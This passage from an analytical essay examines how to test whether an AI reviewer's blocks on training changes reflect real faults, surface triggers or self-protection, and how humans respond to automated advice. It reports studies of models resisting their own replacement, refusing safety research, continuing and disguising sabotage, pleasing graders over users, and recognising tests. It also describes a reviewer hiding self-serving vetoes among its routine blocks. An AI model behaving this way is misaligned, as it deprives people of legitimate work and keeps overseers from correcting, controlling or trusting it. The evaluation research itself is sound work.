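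The company can also test a blocked change on a small model, isolated from anything it could damage. This can reveal a fault that appears at small scale, but a clean trial is little evidence against an ability or trait that emerges only in a much larger model. Milder problems of the same type may be common enough to count. If changes the reviewer rates as dangerous cause many more minor failures in small trials than other changes do, its warnings about severe failures become more credible, but only to the extent that minor and severe failures have the same causes.

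Another approach is to divide the catastrophe into steps that are common enough to test. Suppose it can happen only if the reviewer misses a fault (1 time in 50), the monitoring system misses its effects (1 in 20) and engineers fail to restore the old model in time (1 in 10). A few hundred trials can give a rough estimate of each rate. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli warned that tests of this size can't establish independence. If the same weakness in the company's AI models causes all three failures, the chance could be as high as 1 in 50.

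## Changing the case to find what drives the rejections

An audit sample can show how often the AI reviewer's blocks are wrong, but not what caused them. To find out, the engineers can alter one feature of a blocked change, resubmit it and see whether the reviewer blocks it again. They can alter the change's merits, its wording or how it would affect the reviewer itself. The table shows what result each explanation of the block predicts.

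| Alteration | The reviewer found a real fault | A surface feature triggered the block | The reviewer is protecting its own traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fault, keep the wording | Block disappears | Block remains | Block remains |
| Reword the change, keep its effects | Block remains | Block disappears | Block remains |
| Make the same change to a model that won't replace the reviewer | Block remains | Block remains | Block disappears |

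Removing the fault is hard when nobody knows where it is or whether there is one. The engineers can submit half of the change, then half of whichever part the reviewer still blocks, and so on. If one component out of ten is responsible, they will find it in at most four attempts. They still won't know why the reviewer blocks it, since it might contain a fault, an alarming phrase or something that threatens the reviewer's traits. But they can test one component much more thoroughly than the whole change, and try the other two alterations on it.

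Altering the case so that the change applies to another model can also mislead. A sound reviewer might refuse to rule on its own successor because of a conflict of interest, as a judge might step aside from a relative's case.

### Ruling out chance

A second submission can get a different verdict by chance. Suppose the reviewer blocks 5% of harmless changes at random. The engineers collect 100 of these blocked changes, rename the files and resubmit them, and about 95 pass. About 95 would also have passed with the old names, so the engineers need to resubmit the originals as well to tell whether the names matter. Small effects also take many trials to detect. The engineers would need about 200 verdicts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the block rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level.

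*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in research on AI misbehaviour. Researchers often adjust a test scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove one feature, such as a threat to replace the model, and find that it misbehaves less. This drop doesn't prove that the model was defending itself, because the researchers had picked an unusually provocative version of the scenario and many other edits might have had the same effect.

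In their own study, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), they tried to avoid this by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario. They placed 23 models in 11 simulated workplace settings, varied 12 features independently and collected 628,653 responses. Each response was evidence about all 12 features, and they used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. The company could do the same on a smaller scale. If merits, wording and stake each have two settings, eight versions of a change cover every combination.

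Counting incidents without varying the conditions leaves too many explanations open. UK AISI points out that an AI model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, without intending to work against anyone.

### Merits and wording

Some of the clearest examples of the first two alterations come from AI systems that review scientific papers. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed the merits by planting wrong numbers in papers. Five errors lowered the AI reviewers' scores by less than 3.5 points out of 100, even though the reviews quoted some of the wrong numbers. *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues against automating peer review, changed the wording instead. Rewriting by a language model could significantly raise a paper's scores. Because rewriting can make a paper clearer, which may deserve some credit, a stricter test would use versions that readers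 found equally clear.

The planted numbers also show that different things can affect an AI reviewer's comments and its verdict. If the company plants a fault in a training change and the reviewer mentions the fault but approves the change, the company should count that as a miss.

### The system's own stake

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on its own stake by reversing its role. The researchers asked models whether to replace a deployed AI system with a candidate that had slightly better test scores. Each model answered once as the deployed system and once as the candidate, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the deployed system when answering as that system, but recommended replacing it when answering as the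 candidate.

Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the deployed role, biased models often cited switching costs that they dismissed as candidates. When the researchers also asked models to judge as outsiders, their verdicts usually matched the ones they gave as candidates. The most biased models' verdicts as deployed systems often differed from their verdicts as outsiders. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from models resisting replacement rather than promoting themselves.

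The models may have been partly playing a role, arguing for the system they represented as a lawyer argues for a client. Instructions reduced the bias but didn't remove it. One model's rate fell from 77% to 48% when the researchers told it to put the company's interests above its own, and to 32% when they told it to accept replacement.

The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, so the company should test its reviewer on changes whose pros and cons are nearly balanced. A self-protective reviewer may still judge clear cases correctly.

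A low rate can also mean that a model gives in too easily. In a separate test that used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to its own replacement, even by models with lower scores. A reviewer that approved every change to its successor would also show no sign of protecting itself, but it would be useless as a safeguard.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that a conflict between the model's goal and what people wanted was one of the features that most reliably increased misbehaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything hardly mattered, which the researchers took as some evidence that models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They noted that their scenarios made this feature less obvious than the conflicts and threats.

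Even when a model responds strongly to conflict, the reason can be innocent. In one scenario, an employee asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, recent Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. The researchers thought ordinary caution might explain this, since a careful assistant has more reason to check before sending a more contentious email.

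### Refusals to help with safety research

In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to study refusals. They had AI models act as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's actions. They built each scenario from four factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | Safety aims, such as reducing self-preservation or inappropriate whistleblowing, or general aims, such as improving mathematics |
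| Activity | For example, generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors |
| Threat of replacement | The research concerns the assistant itself or a different model |
| Autonomy | The assistant works alone or with a user |

The researchers looked for sabotage and found no confirmed cases in the four models they tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The purpose of the research drove most of the refusals. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, whether the research concerned safety or general improvements.

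This is evidence against a simple form of self-protection, in which a model refuses because its own future is at stake. It isn't conclusive, because a model might have expected the "different" model to replace it. The total could also have stayed the same because the threat increased refusals for some purposes and reduced them for others.

The refusal rates don't measure how often these models would refuse ordinary safety research. The researchers used earlier conversations with the models to choose safety aims they expected to provoke unusual behaviour. They also instructed the simulated user to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. For example, it turned a project to improve mathematics into one about solving students' homework without teaching them. When the researchers removed these instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused general research less often, but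 Opus 4.5 refused it slightly more.

### What the models' reasons suggest

The two models that often refused gave three main reasons. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, saying, for example, that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances and worth keeping. Sometimes they said they shouldn't take part in their own training without human approval. They also described some tasks as too broad, because the work would directly affect models in use or their training data.

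The model's defence of self-preservation is the strongest support for the warning reading, because the developers wanted less of this behaviour and the model favoured keeping it. A model could favour self-preservation in AI systems generally, which would explain why removing the threat to itself made no difference. An AI reviewer with the same preference would block changes that would make any model easier to replace. Testing the same change on an unrelated model wouldn't expose that preference, so the engineers should also check whether the reviewer approves equally risky changes that increase self-preservation.

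The models' concerns about approval and scope are easier to reconcile with good aims, since addressing them would give humans more control. An overseer can test these concerns by supplying the approval or narrowing the task. If the model still refuses, the stated concern probably doesn't fully explain the refusal.

None of the three reasons identifies a technical mistake in the research, so they give little support to the deference reading. They may also not be the real reasons for the refusals. Changing the purpose and counting refusals gives stronger evidence that purpose mattered than the explanations do.

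Some of the refusals look shallow. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts for a study of test recognition until a researcher explained why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 refused the same work even with the explanation. In the tests, Opus 4.5 sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the task.

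### When refusals disappear

UK AISI later expanded its tests to 297 scenarios. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals from Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7. None of the four models tested, which also included Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, started any sabotage.

A second test gave the models a task history in which another model had already begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model may continue sabotage partly because language models tend to continue whatever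 pattern they are given, and AISI considers continued sabotage less direct evidence than sabotage a model starts itself.

A low refusal rate isn't evidence of better or worse alignment. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 both almost never refused, but Mythos Preview was the most likely of the four models to continue sabotage and disguise it, while Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage.

People can at least see from a refusal that the model objects. A model could instead try to stop a project covertly by accepting the work and doing it badly. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran the study, reported that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. This could result from limited ability or limited effort, and the refusal rate wouldn't capture either.

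A drop in the number of changes the AI reviewer blocks would be just as ambiguous. The sound reviewer in the earlier example blocks about 92 of 1,000 unreviewed changes, 45 of them harmful. If a retrained version blocks only 50, it may have eliminated most of its false rejections, or it may have stopped catching most harmful changes. The company can find out which by planting known faults and checking how many the new version catches.

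### Pleasing a grader or serving users

An AI reviewer might also block changes because it predicts that blocking them will score well. Developers often train models with a grader, an automated process that scores the models' outputs. A model that has learned to get high scores behaves just like one that has learned to serve users, as long as the grader gives high scores for what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these two aims by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing the grader's preferences. Stating those preferences in the prompt might have led capable models to recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

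Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, the model may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The documents therefore gave the grader and another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, opposite preferences. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy showed a behaviour:

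Gap = rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the other party doesn't − rate when their preferences are reversed

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader, and a negative one means it tends to follow the other party.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during capabilities training and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

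To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to the model's training, because the model had favored the grader even more before training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. That training increased the average gap from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

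The finding about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. A gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents while working.

### Adapting the experiment to rejections

In an online discussion, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers suggests that the method might also detect secret loyalties. The company could use a version of it to test whether its reviewer blocks changes to protect one of the reviewer's own traits.

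Suppose the trait is a habit of flattering users. The company trains two copies of the reviewer on documents that say the company has decided to remove this habit from its models. The first copy's documents say that data mix A removes the habit and mix B preserves it, and the second copy's documents say the reverse. Both copies then review the same proposals to use mix A.

Gap = block rate when the reviewer believes mix A removes the habit − block rate when it believes mix A preserves the habit

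A self-protective reviewer would block mix A more often when it believed the mix would remove the habit, so the gap would be positive. A reviewer that served the company's aims would have more reason to block mix A when it believed the mix would preserve the habit, so the gap would be negative. If a real fault in the mix or a surface feature caused the blocks, both copies would block it about equally often. The documents shouldn't describe any AI blocking a change, because the copies might imitate it.

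To test whether the reviewer blocks changes to earn credit, the documents for one copy could instead say that its grader rewards frequent blocks while the engineers want few. The documents for the other copy could say that its grader rewards infrequent blocks while the engineers want many.

These experiments require retraining the system, which a bank that buys a screening tool may not be able to do. Their results also apply directly only to the altered copies. The company has to assume that the extra training changed the intended beliefs and little else.

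### Second opinions from other models

The company can also have a different model review the same change. A second rejection adds less evidence if the two models make the same mistakes.

Suppose a change has passed careful human review, and a block from one AI model leaves a 7% chance that it is harmful. A second model, which blocks 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones, also blocks it. If the two models' verdicts are independent once we know whether the change is harmful, the second block raises the chance of harm to about 57%. If the second model repeats half of the first model's false rejections, the chance rises only to about 11%.

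Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes evidence that models share blind spots. In a December 2026 study, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues gave eight models from different families 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the models' reviews omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

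When the models read one another's reviews in discussion, their ratings moved closer together but didn't agree any better with the human ratings. In another part of the study, nine AI systems decided whether to accept papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human ones. The company should therefore collect each model's verdict before any of them sees the others'.

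Human reviewers can be wrong too, and the main measure of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only they had noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Some of the disagreements in Wei's study may therefore be human mistakes. But even excellent reviewers are less of a safeguard if they all miss the same things.

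Agreement that something is present can be much more reliable than agreement that it is absent. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four AI systems to find a type of loan condition in company filings, then had other models read a sample of the filings in full. These models found a condition in 138 of 140 sampled filings that all four systems had flagged, but also in 16 of 220 that none had flagged. The study estimated that all four systems missed about one in eight of the filings that contained a condition. If several models all approve a training change, they may likewise have missed the same fault.

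Comparing models can't reveal a preference they all share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own test, which used three AI judges to check for favoritism toward models from the same family. If all three favored a certain style of prose, the comparison wouldn't show it. Similarly, if AI models in general had learned to resist the same kind of correction, a unanimous panel could make a misaligned block look well founded. Second opinions are better at exposing a fault that only one reviewer has. If several differently trained models approve a change that the reviewer blocked, the engineers have a good case for testing the effects of altering the wording and the stake.

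### When the system recognises a test

All these experiments assume that a system treats test cases as it treats real ones. Souly and colleagues checked this by asking models to tell simulated sessions from real ones recorded at AISI. The best model was right 62% of the time on ordinary coding tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Models did much better on the safety-research scenarios, largely because those tasks were unusually sensitive.

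A model that can identify a test when asked may not suspect one unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. A sensitive task might raise the same suspicion in real use, and the test may then still predict behaviour fairly well. In the follow-up, all four models could reliably identify the test scenarios when asked, and Kirk and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was notably likely to raise the possibility unprompted. Its record of never continuing sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

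A model's recognition of a test can also distort comparisons between versions of a case. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding a goal conflict made some Claude models more likely to mention a test. An experimenter who adds a conflict may therefore also change whether the model recognizes the case as a test.

Artificial tests can exaggerate misbehaviour as well as hide it. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs, often because they were too eager to play a role or pursue a goal. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

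The company has a real queue of proposed changes, so it can make its tests more realistic than an outside researcher can. It can add altered versions of past changes to that queue, with the usual tools, logs and deadlines. A change aimed at the reviewer's own traits may still stand out if such changes are rare.

Passing a test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned reviewer would have recognised the test. Suppose the company initially sees a 10% chance that the reviewer is misaligned. It plants five harmless changes that would make the next model less like the reviewer, and the reviewer approves them all. A misaligned reviewer that normally blocks 80% of such changes would almost never approve all five, so the chance of misalignment would fall to less than 0.01%. But if it recognised nine tests in ten and approved those changes as a sound reviewer would, the chance would fall only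 to about 7%.

A strategic reviewer could also block some unrelated changes in its real reviews, so that the changes that threatened it didn't stand out among those it blocked. That would increase its total number of false rejections, which the company can look for separately. A reviewer that saved its blocks for a few decisions that mattered greatly to it would be harder to detect, because its good behavior on every routine change would leave the company almost nothing to compare. For those decisions, denying the reviewer a veto would be safer than relying on an experiment to reveal its aims.

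## How people respond to rejections they cannot check

By the calculations so far, the head of training should follow some of the AI reviewer's blocks, override others and hold a few. People who work with automated advice often drift toward one extreme instead. Some follow it despite having information that shows it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. Others reject it after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are, which is called *algorithm aversion*. People who receive many false warnings may stop paying attention to warnings altogether, which is called *alarm fatigue*. If overseers can't avoid these habits, a company might do better to follow every block or none.

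### Following too readily and dismissing too readily

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. All of them had the scan in front of them, so they could have seen that the suggestion was wrong.

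*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as the engineers would if they dropped a good change because the reviewer wrongly blocked it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The engineers would make this error if they stopped checking the changes that the reviewer approved. Complex tasks and time pressure make both errors more likely, and the engineers face these conditions when a training run is on hold.

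Evidence of algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. In a later study, people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Engineers rarely see proof that a block was wrong, but they see many that they believe are wrong, and that may be enough to turn them against the reviewer.

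### Call screeners with faulty risk scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how trained staff respond to bad advice in real decisions. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system labeled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating. The fault sometimes made the system calculate scores from wrong data, such as zeros in place of a family's history.

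The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 sets of allegations from before and after the system's introduction, and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The workers did use the scores. They investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, but chose more of the high-risk ones after the system was introduced. But they did not follow the scores blindly. They investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label, compared with 57% of those that had the label by mistake.

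Scores that were too low are closest to false rejections, because a low score counts against an investigation. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as the agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. The service figures leave out the calls that workers closed, so they can't show how many children the workers missed.

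The result is encouraging, but the workers had advantages that the engineers lack. They heard the call and could look up the correct records, so they had the information the score was missing. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. In the study, a score counts as wrong if it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct data, so the results don't cover faults in the model itself.

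It is possible to work out how selective an overseer must be for case-by-case judgment to beat a blanket rule. As before, p is the chance that a blocked change is harmful, H the cost of a wrong approval and B the cost of a wrong block. If the company would otherwise follow every block, letting the engineers override some of them pays only when:

(share of false blocks overridden) / (share of correct blocks overridden) > (p × H) / ((1 − p) × B)

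For changes that nobody has reviewed, p is 44% after a block. With the costs used earlier, overriding some blocks is better than deferring to all of them only if the engineers override false blocks at least about eight times as often as correct ones. For carefully reviewed changes, p is 7%, and overriding every block is better than deferring to every block. Deferring to some blocks is better still if the engineers follow correct blocks at least 1.3 times as often as false ones.

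Allegheny's workers investigated calls that had been scored too low about twice as often as other calls with similar scores. Engineers with roughly that much skill could do some good by choosing which blocks to follow when the changes have been carefully reviewed, but would do harm by choosing which blocks to override when the changes haven't been reviewed. Screening calls and judging blocked changes are very different tasks, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that overseers can realistically follow some blocks and override others when they have information of their own and the decision is close.

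### Sepsis alerts and alarm fatigue

Hospitals use prediction systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. With an alert, as with a block, professionals are expected to act on a danger that they may not see. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used model from the health-records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a doctor would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

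Doctors made much more use of TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors or other qualified staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. A 2022 companion study looked at 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

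That comparison was not randomized, so staff may have responded faster to patients with clearer symptoms, or on better-run wards, in ways the adjustment did not capture. One of the senior researchers had also founded a company that sells the system. TREWS differed from Epic's model in more than accuracy, since it asked staff to record an evaluation of each alert. Still, a warning can help a patient only if somebody acts on it, and people have more reason to act on warnings that are often right.

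A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, since most of the alerts didn't matter. But in a 2017 study of reminders in primary care, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that a doctor's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one during the same visit. This suggests that the number of reminders affected doctors' decisions, as well as their content.

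The engineers overseeing the AI reviewer would be under similar strain. If 7% of blocks on carefully reviewed changes are correct, they will see about 13 false blocks for every true one, a worse ratio than the Michigan doctors would have faced. Overriding these blocks is the right policy at ordinary stakes. But engineers who get into the habit may also override a block on a change that could do 100 times as much harm, where even a 1% risk justifies deferring. The company could reduce this danger by logging routine blocks and interrupting people only when the stakes are high enough to change the decision.

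### Whether people and AI do better together

The studies so far concern particular systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that combining them helped when the person was better and hurt when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

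These losses were mostly in tasks where people made decisions, while people who used AI to create content tended to gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so the finding might not apply to newer systems.

A larger analysis by the same team suggests that it wasn't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code studies of generative AI, and people made small checks. By October 2026, the collection held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, which put different measures of performance on one scale.

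| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a typical result for people with AI in the 2026 analysis would beat about 70% of results for people alone, but only about 36% of results for whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second comparison uses only 171 measurements because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular company.

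Taken alone, these findings seem to favor automatic deference whenever the AI is the better judge, but the experiments measured performance on a task, not whether people would notice an AI with aims of its own. Keeping people involved may be worth a small loss of accuracy if they can catch such an AI. Suppose an aligned system would be right 73% of the time alone and 69% with people, as in the example above. Suppose a misaligned one would be right 27% of the time alone and 50% with people, who catch some of its worst decisions. Involving people then lowers accuracy by 4 points if the system is aligned and raises it by 23 if it is not, so it improves accuracy on average if the chance of misalignment is above about 15%.

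Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work. That gives some support to using the reviewer's hints about where to look for a fault and leaving the testing to the engineers. The finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### What explanations add

Vaccaro and colleagues report that people gained more from AI in experiments where it explained itself, although this finding is exploratory too. It also doesn't show that explanations helped people recognize mistakes. If the AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will raise their average performance.

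Experiments that separate good advice from bad are less encouraging. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases with chest x-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy |
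|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the x-ray the model based its answer on. For the biased models, these parts had nothing to do with the correct diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians. Yet the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

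Explanations can be more useful when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving maze puzzles relied less on wrong answers when the puzzle was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made a mistake easy to spot. The reviewer's mention of instability late in training is hard to check because doing so would take a long and expensive run. An engineer could confirm a claim like "The learning rate is ten times the approved value" in a minute. The company should therefore ask the reviewer for testable claims and give little weight to an explanation that only sounds reasonable.

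Allegheny's score came with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing workers the data behind it might have exposed the fault. It might equally have discouraged them from opening the original records, and they would then have missed more of the calls that were scored too low.

### Procedures for handling a rejection

Changing when people see an AI's suggestions may reduce over-reliance where explanations don't. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

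Recording a judgment first can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read x-rays with an AI tool. Those who wrote down their findings before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. The company should therefore have engineers record their estimate of the risk before they see the reviewer's verdict, then weigh that estimate as evidence rather than defend it. Over time, the records would also show how often the engineers were right.

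Many institutions demand a justification only from people who disagree with the system. Allegheny's workers needed approval to close a case with a mandatory label, but not to open one. This makes agreement the easier choice, especially near a deadline. If overseers also had to give written reasons for deferring, they would at least have to ask what supports the rejection. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, people made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. This supports requiring reasons for both choices only indirectly, because the experiment did not compare that rule with requiring reasons only for disagreement, and direct evidence is hard to find.

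Written reasons are an imperfect record of how people decide. Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) argues that even honest judges often give reasons that don't fully match the ones they acted on. A judge who is unsure which legal principle is right may sensibly consider several but write an opinion that relies on one. The head of training might likewise defer because of a vague unease, then cite instability as the reason. The company should ask for the estimated chance of harm along with the reasons, because it can later compare the estimates with outcomes for changes that go ahead.

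A second reviewer costs more, so it matters where the company uses one. In a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system sent most scans to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the improvement may not have come only from how second readers were assigned. The company could similarly use second reviewers for high-stakes blocks, and withhold the first reviewer's opinion until the second has given theirs.

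Asking the AI system to reconsider is easy but unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* tested 14 models with challenges that offered no new evidence, such as "That's completely false". GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and one small DeepSeek model in 40%. The paper cites earlier work in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "Are you sure?", and became less accurate as a result. If the reviewer withdraws a block under this kind of pressure, the company has learned almost nothing about the change. An apology is also unreliable, since models in the study kept their original claim in 59% of the cases where they apologized.

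A time limit keeps a hold from gradually becoming deference, though the rationale for it is clearer than the evidence. In the earlier example, a test of a carefully reviewed change was worth running for three days but not four, so three days would be a sensible limit. The company must also decide in advance what happens when time runs out. At the usual costs, a carefully reviewed change should go ahead and an unreviewed one should not. A limit could do harm if engineers learned to wait it out instead of investigating.

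The Allegheny case gives the strongest reason to send repeated unexplained rejections to people who investigate the system. The workers corrected for many wrong scores one call at a time, but apparently did not discover that a software fault was causing them. Each worker needed only to decide what to do about one family. Somebody who compared the overrides across the whole hotline might have noticed how often workers treated low scores as too low. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record overrides and use patterns of disagreement to monitor the system.

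Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to a program run by NASA, whose analysts look for hazards that recur across flights. This is a precedent for separating the person who must act now from the people who look for a cause, although it isn't a controlled test of the same procedure for AI. The company's investigators should also receive the blocks that engineers followed, because otherwise a team that always defers will send them nothing, however faulty the reviewer is.

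### European rules on oversight

When a rejection affects a member of the public, the law may require some of these safeguards. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The high-risk list doesn't include systems that review changes to AI training, so these duties would not cover the company's reviewer.

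The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

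Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the Act for this reason. The post favors a proposal by the scholar Ben Green, under which an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system and submit it for democratic approval, instead of relying on individuals to catch the system's mistakes. The evidence above supports part of this criticism. Skilled people catch some errors, but what they catch depends on their information, workload and the order in which they see things, and a right to override guarantees none of these.

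Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
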